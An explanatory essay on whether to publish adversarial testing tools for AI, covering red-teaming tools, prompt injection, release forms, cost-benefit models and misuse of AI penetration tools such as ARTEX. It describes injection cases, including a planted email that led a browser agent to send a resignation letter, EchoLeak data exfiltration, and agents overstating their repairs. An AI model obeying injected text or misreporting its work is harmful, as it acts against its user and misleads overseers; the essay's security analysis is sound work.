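# Disclosure policies for adversarial testing tools in AI security

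## What adversarial testing tools are and the ways to release them

An adversarial testing tool is software that attacks a system so that the people responsible for it can find and fix its weaknesses. Security engineers have used such software for decades. Two of the best-known programs are nmap, which maps the machines and services on a network, and Metasploit, which packages ready-made attacks on known flaws. Anyone can download them, and both defenders and intruders use them. Similar tools now exist for AI systems. They send large numbers of hostile inputs to a chatbot or an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as sending email) and record which ones work.

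The builder of an adversarial testing tool has to decide who else may have it. They can publish the code, which makes the tool available to every defender and attacker who wants it, or keep it private, which denies it to both. Several arrangements between these two differ in who can run the tool, who can read its code and whether the builder can later change that decision.

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its attacker, by hand or with software. In AI the term has broadened, and the glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, applies it to any structured search for flaws in an AI system, "including unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives two examples from real exercises: an office assistant that leaks company data to outsiders, which involves an attacker, and a chatbot that gives false legal advice, which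 does not.

A jailbreak is an input, typed by the attacker, that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, meant to make the system act against its user or operator, so the person at the keyboard is usually the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user types the instructions. Prompt injection works because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It receives both as a single sequence of text and predicts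 what comes next.

Dual-use describes anything useful for both defence and attack. Testing tools are dual-use almost by definition, since they must be able to break a system to find its flaws. The general-purpose models underlying many of these tools are also dual-use. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, they can identify software flaws and write the code that exploits them.

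### Five tools and their parts

An AI-testing tool is an adversarial testing tool whose target is an AI model or an application built on one. Five free ones come up often. The licences below come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which lists them as they appeared on the code-hosting site GitHub on 9 November 2026.

- NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* is a command-line program, under the Apache 2.0 licence, that runs more than 190 probes against a model or application and reports how often each one succeeds.
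- Microsoft's *PyRIT* is a toolkit, under the MIT licence, with which a red team can run automated scans, script attacks that unfold over many turns of conversation, or test by hand.
- The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a general framework for evaluating language models, under the MIT licence, in which security tests are one use among many.
- AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced, is an MIT-licensed test environment that gives AI agents ordinary jobs to do and plants injections in the data they read along the way.
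- Tencent's *A.I.G*, short for AI-Infra-Guard, is an Apache-licensed platform that scans AI agents, their add-ons and the servers they run on, and also tests models against jailbreaks.

Both licences are permissive. Anyone may run, change and share the code, and sell products based on it, provided they keep the copyright and licence notices. Neither licence restricts who may use the code or for what purpose. Tencent also requests a visible credit in any product that builds on A.I.G, but this does not limit what the code may be used for.

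An adversarial testing tool can have up to six parts: the program that runs the tests, a library of attacks, sometimes a trained attacker model, test scenarios, a scoring method, and the results that accumulate with use. These parts carry quite different risks, and a builder can publish some and withhold others.

The program that runs the tests, or runner, connects to the target, sends the inputs and records the results. Without any attacks loaded, it gives an attacker little help, since sending text to a model is easy. CSET, which surveyed 23 red-teaming resources, cites Inspect as the typical example of a tool that is mostly a runner and requires testers to bring their own data and write their own code. That description fits Inspect's core, but the institute that develops it also supplies over 200 ready-made evaluations.

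People who worry about publication usually have the attack library in mind. In garak, the library consists of the probes and what NVIDIA calls buffs, which encode, paraphrase or translate a prompt before sending it. Much of any such library is already public. Dark Reading's *Generative AI Security Tools Go Open Source* (2024) dates one jailbreaking method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, to December 2023, and garak now includes it as a module. A fixed set of attacks also becomes dated unless a developer keeps adding new methods, and CSET found that many tools have no active developer. Two of the ten open-source tools in the Agent Security Index comparison had gone more than nine months without a change to their code. CSET classes garak as a fixed set, but that label no longer quite fits, because NVIDIA now describes a mix of static, dynamic and adaptive probes.

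A trained attacker model invents attacks instead of looking them up. OpenAI built one to test ChatGPT Atlas, its AI browser, in which an agent reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. The company trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a reward for success, so that it learns from its own failures, as ITPro reports. Many tools use simpler attackers. PyRIT, for example, can use an off-the-shelf model to attack the target. This difference matters a lot when deciding what to release. Anyone can rent an off-the-shelf model, so withholding only the code around it keeps little from outsiders. Building a specially trained attacker takes computing time and know-how that outsiders may not have. The trained model is also easy to leave out of a release because it is a separate file. NVIDIA already keeps model files and large text collections outside garak's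 code repository.

Test scenarios are staged situations in which the target acts. Those in AgentDojo include a simulated workspace and a travel-booking app. The UK AI Security Institute offers its own version of AgentDojo that runs on Inspect, so testers already combine one project's scenarios with another's runner.

Scoring determines whether an attack worked. In garak, detectors do this by checking each response for a particular failure. More than half of the evaluation tools in CSET's survey use an AI model as the judge, and CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable those judgments are. Releasing a scorer is riskier than it looks, because a program that improves its attacks by trial and error needs a signal for which attempts succeeded, and a good scorer provides that signal to attackers as well as testers.

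The results range from a single number, the share of attacks that succeeded, to a complete log of every input and response. Publishing the number reveals little, and CSET calls such figures a primary feature of most red-teaming reports. garak also writes a "hit log" of the attempts that exposed a weakness, which is a list of working attacks if the product is still on the market.

### Attacking AI and attacking with AI

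AI-driven penetration testing tools, such as CyberStrikeAI, use AI agents to attack ordinary software and networks, including web servers, firewalls and office computers. They differ from AI-testing tools in their target, since both kinds of tool can use AI to attack. OpenAI's attacker for Atlas is itself an AI model, but it is an AI-testing tool because it attacks an AI agent.

Adversarial testing tools for AI overlap with conventional security tools. A.I.G, for example, can identify the software behind a running AI service and check it against a list of more than 1,600 known vulnerabilities in over 100 components. These are ordinary software flaws, the kind an intruder would look for in any company's servers, and this part of A.I.G works much like a traditional network scanner.

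The clearest evidence on misuse concerns AI-driven penetration testing tools. It is relevant to AI-testing tools because the builders of both face nearly the same choice about release. Both kinds of tool automate work that used to need a skilled person. An open licence lets anyone use them, and the builder of a downloadable program generally cannot see who runs it. If intruders quickly adopt published penetration testing tools, they probably use published AI-testing tools too. It is harder to infer how much harm follows, for several reasons.

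The most important difference between the flaws is how fully developers can fix them. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into, say, a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which keep the database from ever treating user input as a command. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare. A SQL injection tool will find nothing on a site protected this way, however many people have the tool. Prompt injection has no such remedy, and David C thinks it may never have one, because the model doesn't distinguish between instructions and data. OpenAI takes a similar view, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

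The usual argument for publishing a tool is that its users will repair what it finds. This argument is weaker for prompt injection, because the maker can train the model against the attacks the tool lists, but some other wording will probably still get through. David C warns against filters that block known phrases because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. An attacker who can do that by hand gets less uplift (help beyond what was available anyway) from a library of old wordings, so the argument against publishing one is weaker too. That argument still applies to a trained attacker model, which automates the rewording. Whether the case for or against publishing is weakened more probably depends on which parts of the tool the builder releases.

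Each owner of ordinary software has to install a fix on their own machine, so a published attack can stay useful long after the fix exists. Models that people download and run themselves have the same problem, but the maker of a hosted AI product can update it for everyone at once.

A successful penetration testing tool can give its user access to someone's network, whereas a successful jailbreak yields text, which may be dangerous or merely embarrassing. This difference shrinks as AI agents gain access to mailboxes and files, because an attacker can use prompt injection against such an agent to steal data, much as they would by breaking into a network.

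### Disclosing a flaw and disclosing the tool that found it

Security researchers customarily handle single flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the product's maker first and publish after there has been time for a fix. This has worked for prompt injection too. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a company's mail and documents, and reported it to Microsoft. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how a single crafted email let an outsider extract data without the victim clicking on anything. Aim withheld the details until June, by which time Microsoft had dealt with the problem (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, and SecurityWeek noted that customers did not have to do anything.

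The custom depends on one maker being able to produce a fix, because publishing does much less harm once the fix is released. Even EchoLeak fits this imperfectly. Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, and Microsoft's patch closed the hole only in Copilot.

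A tool that can find many flaws has no single date by which all of them will be fixed. According to Dark Reading, PowerPwn, an open-source tool from the security firm Zenity, found five vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot, and Broken Hill, which the consultancy Bishop Fox released in September 2024, worked on more than two dozen models by the end of that year. Bishop Fox had no single maker to notify. A careful builder could report everything the tool has found so far to each affected company and wait for the fixes before publishing, but this would not address flaws that users find after the release.

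OpenAI's work on Atlas shows both decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal demonstration in which the automated attacker planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came upon the email's hidden instructions while going through the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

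The email by itself exploits a flaw in one product with one maker. If an outside researcher had found it, coordinated disclosure would have worked well, with the researcher telling OpenAI, waiting for the update and then publishing. OpenAI did something close to this with its own discovery. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's defences, and by the time it came out, OpenAI had trained the latest version of Atlas against attacks of this sort. Someone might still try the same email on a rival's assistant, but it should have lost most of its value against Atlas.

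The attacker model that produced the email remains useful after OpenAI updates Atlas, for as long as it keeps finding attacks that work. OpenAI keeps training new versions of the agent against its best attacker, giving priority to the attacks that currently succeed. The maker of another email assistant could use a copy of the model to look for holes in its own product, and a criminal could use one to look for the same holes. How well the model would work against other companies' agents is uncertain, since OpenAI built it to attack its own. Waiting made the email safe to publish, but an embargo of ninety days or a year would not make the model safe to publish, so the builder has to decide who may have it.

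### Forms of release

Builders of testing tools have seven main options. The names are partly conventional, and real products often combine two or three of them.

| Form of release | Who can run it | Who can inspect the code | Who can copy and change it | Can the builder end access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone, under the licence | No. Existing copies keep working, and the permission goes with them |
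| Source-available with limits on use | Anyone who accepts the terms, for the uses they allow | Anyone | Legally, only within the terms; in practice, anyone with the files | On paper, where a user breaks the terms; the copies still work |
| Open core | Anyone for the basic version, customers for the paid additions | Anyone for the basic version, usually only the seller for the additions | Anyone for the basic version only | Not for the basic version; usually yes for the additions |
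| Hosted service | Account holders | The seller | The seller | Yes, by closing the account |
| Testing by the seller's staff | The seller's staff; the client receives a report | The seller | The seller | Yes, though the client keeps the report |
| Vetted access | People or organisations whose identity and purpose the builder has checked | Approved users if they receive the code, otherwise the builder | Approved users if they receive the code and the terms allow it | Yes if the tool stays on the builder's servers; only on paper once users hold the files |
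| In-house only | The builder's staff | The builder's staff | The builder's staff | Outsiders have none to end, barring a leak or theft |

Free AI-testing tools are usually open source. All ten in the Agent Security Index comparison carry the MIT, Apache 2.0 or GPL 3.0 licence, none of which restricts who may use the code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open source, does not allow such restrictions, so a tool whose licence prohibits offensive use is classed as source-available instead. Open-source licences also let anyone, including a malicious user, develop a separate copy of a tool, called a fork, without asking permission. The US AI Safety Institute forked AgentDojo. According to US Department of Commerce records, its additions included an environment for testing whether an attacker can get an agent to run hostile code, and a set of tasks on mass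 data theft that has since been added to the original project.

Promptfoo and Giskard both use the open core model. Giskard, for example, pairs an open testing library with a commercial platform. Tencent takes a similar approach with A.I.G. The downloadable program is free, but a more advanced online version requires an invitation code, with priority for people who have contributed to the project. This restricts access, but it is not vetted access as the table defines it, because Tencent's stated criterion is contribution to the project and includes no check on what the invited person plans to attack.

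One firm can also choose different forms for different products. Bishop Fox sells testing by its own staff but gave Broken Hill away. Many companies have built successful products on the free scanner *garak*, according to its NVIDIA site. A builder could also release parts of a single tool differently, for example by putting the runner and the scorers under an MIT licence, offering the scenarios to vetted users and keeping the trained attacker in-house.

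For a builder who is unsure, the last column probably deserves the most weight. A company that keeps a tool in-house this year can still publish it next year. Once it has published, it can stop maintaining the code, delete the repository or put later versions under a stricter licence, but everyone who holds an earlier copy keeps the files and the right to use them. They do lose updates, which matters for a fixed library of attacks because it goes stale as AI companies train against it, but matters much less for an attacker model that they can keep training themselves.

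## Does publishing a tool help defenders more than attackers?

Developers can't take back a tool once they publish it, so they need to estimate beforehand whether defenders or attackers will gain more from it. Security practitioners have argued about this since the 1990s, mostly over tools for attacking ordinary networks, which they call offensive security tools. The debate intensified again in late 2019, when several practitioners wrote detailed arguments for their positions.

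### The 2019 dispute

Andrew Thompson of Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins, started this debate with a blog post. Thompson accepted that testers need such tools but opposed releasing them to everyone on the internet, drawing on Mandiant's knowledge of real intrusions in which attackers used free programs such as Metasploit and Empire (which controls Windows machines after a break-in). In *Adding to the Dialogue*, daniel-infosec defends Thompson and stresses that some types of tool could stay unrestricted under the proposal.

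In *Security community tools help intruders*, Bejtlich, a former chief security officer of Mandiant, describes three ways that published tools help attackers. Intruders spend far less on developing tools, because researchers have already done the work. Investigators find it harder to tell who is behind an attack when every group uses the same program. Ordinary criminals gain techniques that only a few top groups had before. Bejtlich doubts that anyone can persuade researchers to keep their tools private, and asks only that they publish advice on detection and mitigation at the same time.

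nexus-decode's *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* is a direct reply to Thompson, and scriptjunkie (2019), in *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, outlines arguments on both sides. The case for publishing has four main premises: many defenders cannot afford paid testing, capable attackers already have equivalents, public tools push makers to fix flaws, and other people can check and improve open code.

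### The four premises and their weak points

A free tool lets an organisation that cannot pay for a professional test use its own staff to look for security holes, and lets students learn security testing. Privacy International, in *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools*, does not want security and privacy to be "only for the 1%". AI researchers give a similar justification. In *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed 15 prototypes that use language models to attack computer systems, and found that their developers consistently cited the high cost of penetration testing as a motive.

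A tool only finds vulnerabilities, and somebody still has to fix them. Miessler, in *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, cites a 2018 Gartner study in which 35% of organisations with a chief information officer had no cybersecurity staff. daniel-infosec thinks the vast majority of companies can barely manage basic compliance, but admits that this is an impression from working with them. One reply is that these organisations benefit indirectly, because companies that sell detection software study popular attack tools and update their products to detect them. This is a fair reply, but it partly gives up the claim that a free tool directly helps organisations that cannot afford a paid test. Those organisations often cannot act on the results, and they gain mainly when someone else fixes the product for them.

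Probably the most common defence of publishing is that serious attackers already have equivalent tools. Happe and Cito quote a researcher named Rad, who argues that restrictions hurt law-abiding people more because criminals can buy the same technology on black markets. Restricted tools also leak. The makers of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for controlling compromised machines, check who their buyers are, yet nexus-decode reports that most Cobalt Strike servers visible on the internet run cracked copies. Even the US National Security Agency lost part of its toolkit to a group called the Shadow Brokers, who published it.

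daniel-infosec considers this the best argument on the other side, and answers that attackers would still have to build or buy their own tools. They have limited money and time, so whatever they spend on development they cannot spend on attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, add that the most capable attackers are the wrong group to look at. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have produced it themselves. Many intruders do use published tools, as the security firm Intezer set out to map in research described in Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020).

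Supporters of release respond that a well-known tool is easier to catch, so an attacker who uses one gives up stealth for convenience. Without a public tool such as Empire, attackers might write something that no defender had seen. Known tools are easier to catch for organisations that can deploy new detection rules quickly, which again depends on staffing. The objection to release still seems stronger, because although a few groups have equivalent tools, the harm depends on how many others don't.

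Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from the memory of a Windows computer, is the best example of a public tool that led to a fix. scriptjunkie credits it with prompting two Windows defences, Protected Process Light and later Credential Guard. The notes to a podcast episode, *2020-009-Dave Kennedy, Offensive Tool release (Part 1)* (2020), quote a practitioner who has repeatedly seen vendors do nothing until something is public.

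Private reports with a deadline also create pressure, however, and they don't give anyone a tool. Google's Project Zero gives a maker 90 days to release a fix and normally waits another 30 before publishing the details. But a single report usually leads to a single fix, whereas Mimikatz demonstrated a technique and Microsoft responded with protections against that technique. This is an advantage of publishing, although attackers could use Mimikatz freely while Windows users waited for the protections. The advantage also depends on a general defence being possible, which so far is not the case for prompt injection.

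Scientists support the premise about open code more than practitioners do. Happe and Cito quote the team behind Cybench, a set of security tasks for AI agents, who released their code so that others could reproduce the results and build on them. But attackers can read and improve the code too. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out that a malicious user can find and remove the safeguards in an open tool. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, the author, who has usually favoured sharing among professionals, doubts that the old balance will hold now that AI models learn from what researchers publish. However, Happe and colleagues note that language models can turn a compiled program back into source code, so distributing a program without its source gives less protection than before.

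Silic surveyed practitioners, who agreed that dual-use technology has both benefits and harms, according to the summary that Happe and Cito quote. This doesn't show whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Happe and Cito knew of no academic research on the ethics of open-source penetration testing tools.

### How publishers justify their decisions

Of the 15 prototypes in Happe and Cito's review, 13 came with some discussion of ethics and 10 with published code. The most common argument for publication, made in 60% of cases, was that defenders need to prepare for attackers who use AI. Only three papers gave concrete advice on detecting such attacks or built suggestions for repair into the prototype, as Bejtlich had asked. Some justifications also fit poorly with the results. The paper on the Incalmo prototype reported that language models using it fully succeeded at multistage attacks in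 5 of 10 test environments, but argued in its ethics section that the tool's few capabilities limited the harm it could do.

Happe and Cito lean towards openness. They recommend reporting any flaws found to the makers first, while releasing the general-purpose tool like older security tools.

A more developed set of rules is in Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, which researchers at the security company Endgame wrote in early 2019, before it became part of Elastic. OpenAI had just withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Endgame had published tools that attackers could conceivably use, and the researchers set out four principles behind those decisions:

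- Debate the release beforehand, and include people with no stake in it.
- Follow the accepted rules of responsible disclosure, an older name for coordinated disclosure.
- Expect public criticism and welcome it as a check.
- Give other authors the benefit of the doubt about their own decisions to release or withhold.

Endgame also published a defence with each attack technique. One of its tools learned by trial and error to alter malicious files until they got past antivirus software based on machine learning. The company published the best defence it knew of, tested the tool on an imitation of commercial products, and judged that attackers had much easier ways to avoid detection. Another release, EMBER, was a dataset and a malware-detecting model. Endgame acknowledged that attackers could learn from it, but thought its value to researchers and defenders outweighed that risk.

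The four principles mostly describe how to reach a decision and say little about when to withhold a tool. The antivirus example rests on an estimate, made by the people who wanted to publish the tool, that it helped attackers very little. Endgame did see a limit to the case for publishing, because fake text and images exploit human perception, which no one can patch. For dangerous models of this kind, its researchers proposed an outside review and a published report with a mitigation strategy.

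In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, Caudill (2020) would judge each release by what best protects end users, but concedes that this standard is highly subjective. A tool's builder can make it slightly less subjective by writing down the quantities involved.

### A simple calculation

The benefit of publishing a tool is roughly:

defenders who adopt it × share who fix what it finds × loss avoided by each

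The harm is roughly:

attackers who use it × share who lacked an equivalent × loss caused by each

All the figures in the following table are invented.

| Case | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1,000 × 0.3 × $10,000 = $3m | 50 × 0.2 × $200,000 = $2m | +$1m |
| Fewer defenders fix what they find | 1,000 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $1m | 50 × 0.2 × $200,000 = $2m | −$1m |
| More attackers lacked an equivalent | 1,000 × 0.3 × $10,000 = $3m | 50 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $5m | −$2m |
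| Hosted model, quickly patched | 1,000 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $8m | 50 × 0.2 × $50,000 = $0.5m | +$7.5m |
| Downloadable model, rarely updated | 1,000 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $1m | 50 × 0.2 × $300,000 = $3m | −$2m |

With the starting figures, publishing does net harm if the share of defenders who fix their systems falls below 0.2, or if the share of attackers who lacked an equivalent tool rises above 0.3. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one guesses that the defenders' share is 0.15 and the other guesses 0.25. Neither side in 2019 gave a measured value for either share, though daniel-infosec called for a survey of how many organisations can respond to new tools and how quickly.

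In the hosted case, a single update by the maker raises the share of defenders protected to 0.8, even if most of them never hear of the tool. Attackers can cause damage only until that update. If the update stops only some attacks, as is likely with prompt injection, both figures move back towards their values in the starting case or end up worse.

In the downloadable case, the share is 0.1, assuming that few companies using the model install the new version. Updates do not stop someone who wants dangerous output from the model, because that person can keep running an old copy, which the developer cannot recall. But the same person may have little need for a published jailbreak, because anyone with the model's files can also retrain it to weaken its safeguards. That would lower the share of attackers who lacked an equivalent, and so reduce the harm from the tool.

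The calculation also counts no harm from attackers who already had an equivalent tool, although a free one may save them money. It treats all defenders as alike and leaves out timing. A tool that reaches defenders three months before attackers could have a very different effect from one that reaches both on the same day.

### What the theories assume

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Swire starts from two sayings that seem to conflict, the computer scientists' "there is no security through obscurity" and the soldiers' "loose lips sink ships." His model sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Openness suits open-source software because its flaws are hard to keep secret and publicity prompts programmers to fix them. The model favors secrecy for a minefield, since an army has little to learn from outsiders about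 where it put the mines. The model uses "high" and "low" rankings rather than numbers, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes.

Secrecy helps defenders most before attackers have had a chance to learn. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), distinguishes first attacks from repeated ones, and considers what attackers learn from each attempt and whether they tell one another. Anyone can send a hosted chatbot thousands of prompts, see every reply and share the ones that worked. On this view, hiding the chatbot's weaknesses delays attackers only briefly, which favours publishing. But the model is about hiding information, and a tool also does work that an attacker would otherwise have to do. Someone who already knows that a weakness exists may still be unable to exploit it without the software.

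Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis of publishing AI research comes closest to the calculation above. They consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. For defenders, they consider how many people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. They cover only deliberate misuse and leave out the wider benefits of open science. They do not accept the likelihood that another group will soon publish the same thing as a reason to publish, and they say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

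Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication reduces security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Patches for ordinary software are often quick to write and easy to distribute, but many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are much harder to change. They give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice.

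AI-testing tools fall somewhere between these cases, because a company can update the software they attack, but the update often gives only partial protection. Different parts of a tool also help different attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe expect published code to be most useful to less capable attackers, because capable ones could write it themselves from the paper. They expect trained model files to be most useful to attackers who cannot afford the training.

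*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) adds timing to the analysis by treating the release of an AI model as a game with three players. An AI company decides whether to release a new model to everyone at once, to defenders first, or to nobody. A defender and an attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the shipped patch. Each step has a fixed weekly chance of success, which is higher with better AI.

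The average wait for a step is one divided by its weekly chance of success. With the rates that Landolt and colleagues use for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April 2026, an attacker needs on average 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks, to get a working exploit. The defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks and the defender usually ships the patch first.

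The full game leads to the same conclusion. As the model that both sides share improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses fall only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2 units (one unit is a week's exploitation of a completely unpatched flaw). Giving defenders Mythos Preview first cuts the losses to 9.5 units and the attack frequency to 0.26. Landolt and colleagues then varied the rates at random to allow for uncertainty, and giving defenders some head start was the company's best choice in 80% to 95% of the runs.

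These results depend on rates that Landolt and colleagues estimated by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and interpret benchmark scores, so the rates are informed guesses. They even affect who is ahead. In the same calculation with the rates for GPT-4o, the defender ships a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker finishes after 39. The game also assumes that attackers don't get the model early and that an installed patch closes the flaw permanently.

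The closest equivalent of the head start for testing tools is to give a tool to the makers of the affected products some months before publishing it. The game supports this only where makers can really fix what the tool finds, so the support is weaker for prompt injection, which is harder to fix.

### Attack and repair by AI agents

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues asked AI agents to attack and repair the same vulnerable software. Two of the researchers also worked on *The Oracle's Gambit*. They used five software environments whose flaws had no public write-ups or fixes, so that the agents could not look up the answers, and graded the work with fixed tests. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over seven combinations of a model and the software that runs it.

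| Environment | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because a repair also had to keep the program working. Heldt and colleagues chose the environments from their own areas of expertise, so the averages don't describe software in general. Repair also scored higher in two separate sets of cryptographic tasks.

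In a test on 209 publicly known memory flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. The older GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more flaws than it exploited, 175 to 161, but this difference could be due to chance.

Many repairs were fragile. In 524 test intervals during defenders' work, the original exploit no longer worked, but another exploit succeeded in 92 (18%). Some of these intervals captured unfinished work, so this isn't a failure rate for finished patches. In a further experiment, the attacker could read the defender's patch and respond to it, and won 115 of 117 rounds. This result overstates how often the attacker defeated a working patch, because the attacker also won whenever the patch broke the program. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail.

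The study does not measure the effect of publishing a tool. Heldt and colleagues use "help" to mean how well an agent performs on its own, with no comparison to what a person could have done without it. The experiment released no tool to the public, and its targets were ordinary software. The study is still useful for estimating the share of defenders who fix what they find, which is one number in the calculation. Agents claimed a complete repair in 12 of the graded cases in the nonpublic environments, and 9 of those repairs fell short of full marks. A small company that runs a free AI tool and trusts its report may wrongly think it is safe. For illustration, if 18% of the repairs in the starting case failed, the benefit would fall from $3m to about $2.5m. That would still exceed the harm of $2m, but by about half the original margin.

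### Tools that get stronger after release

The results for the 209 flaws also show how much depends on the model. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex ran in the same software, OpenCode, but one was better at attack and the other may have been better at repair. Publishers of AI-driven penetration testing tools usually release only the software around the model, and users choose which model to connect.

Happe and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that AI agents differ from older tools because the builder can't fully predict what an agent will do, how far the effects will reach or who will be able to use it. Metasploit gave many more people access to working exploits, but its set of exploits was fixed and the operator chose the target. The three researchers expect attackers to gain more in the short term, though defenders may benefit later from cheaper testing. They say a builder should withhold a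 tool that lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it aids defence. This position is more cautious than the one Happe and Cito took in 2025. It rests on argument, mainly that attacking costs less than defending. The paper acknowledges an unresolved conflict between the hacker tradition of disclosure, which favours open release, and design ethics, which favours limits on use.

When a new generation of models arrived around November 2025, the reported success rate of Cochise, an AI agent for penetration testing, rose by a factor of 16 to 25. In a fifth of the papers in the 2025 review, researchers had justified their work partly by saying that the prototype was not yet good enough for real attacks. A better model can invalidate that argument without anyone changing the tool. Defenders get the better model too, but they still have to write, test and install their fixes. A builder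 estimating harm should therefore consider the models that users will probably have in a year or two, since the published code will still be available then.

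## What is known about misuse

Attackers quickly adopted AI-driven penetration testing tools in 2026. Security companies and government agencies have linked two open-source tools, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, to attacks on banks, ministries, telecoms companies and educational institutions. It is much harder to tell how many of those attacks would have failed, or never happened, without the tools. Anyone deciding whether to publish a tool needs to know this, because the harm from publication depends on how many attackers had no equivalent.

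### What would show uplift

An attacker who used ARTEX might otherwise have used a similar free program, written one, or done the work by hand more slowly. The choice of ARTEX therefore shows that the attacker found it convenient, but not that it made the attack possible.

The best evidence of uplift would be an experiment in which people of similar skill attack the same test network, some with the tool and some without. Without such an experiment, investigators can check whether a group attacked more targets, or harder ones, after it adopted a tool, and how much work the tool left to its user. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a data and testing company, applies this last idea to the answers of AI models. Someone who receives working code only has to find a target, while someone who receives an explanation of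 an attack also has to write the code.

Nobody can rerun a real break-in without the tool to see what difference it made. But investigators sometimes report a change in a group's behaviour, or describe the work its human members still did.

### Attacks with ARTEX

A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised testing within agreed limits. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them, from the first survey of a target to the removal of data. Autumn-27 withdrew the code in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

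Attackers were using ARTEX by August, according to an FBI alert of 13 November reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The FBI lists victims in finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare and several other sectors. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, thieves took personal information on about 67,000 people. After a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. The FBI doesn't say how many of these attempts succeeded. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim.

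By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet. That shows wide adoption, but some of the consoles may belong to legitimate testers. The FBI alert coincided with a run of outages at American companies and agencies, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking the outages to the tool.

*Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers found attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks to search public code on GitHub for passwords and keys that developers had left there by mistake. The attackers then used such credentials to enter other organisations' systems. ARTEX may have added little to the search itself, since ordinary scanning programs can already find exposed keys.

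The most useful evidence on uplift comes from the security company CrowdStrike's investigation of an espionage group with links to China, which it calls Vapor Panda. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the investigation. Vapor Panda started using ARTEX on 17 October, and over the next 11 days it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, US defence companies and telecoms providers. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them, or fewer than 5%.

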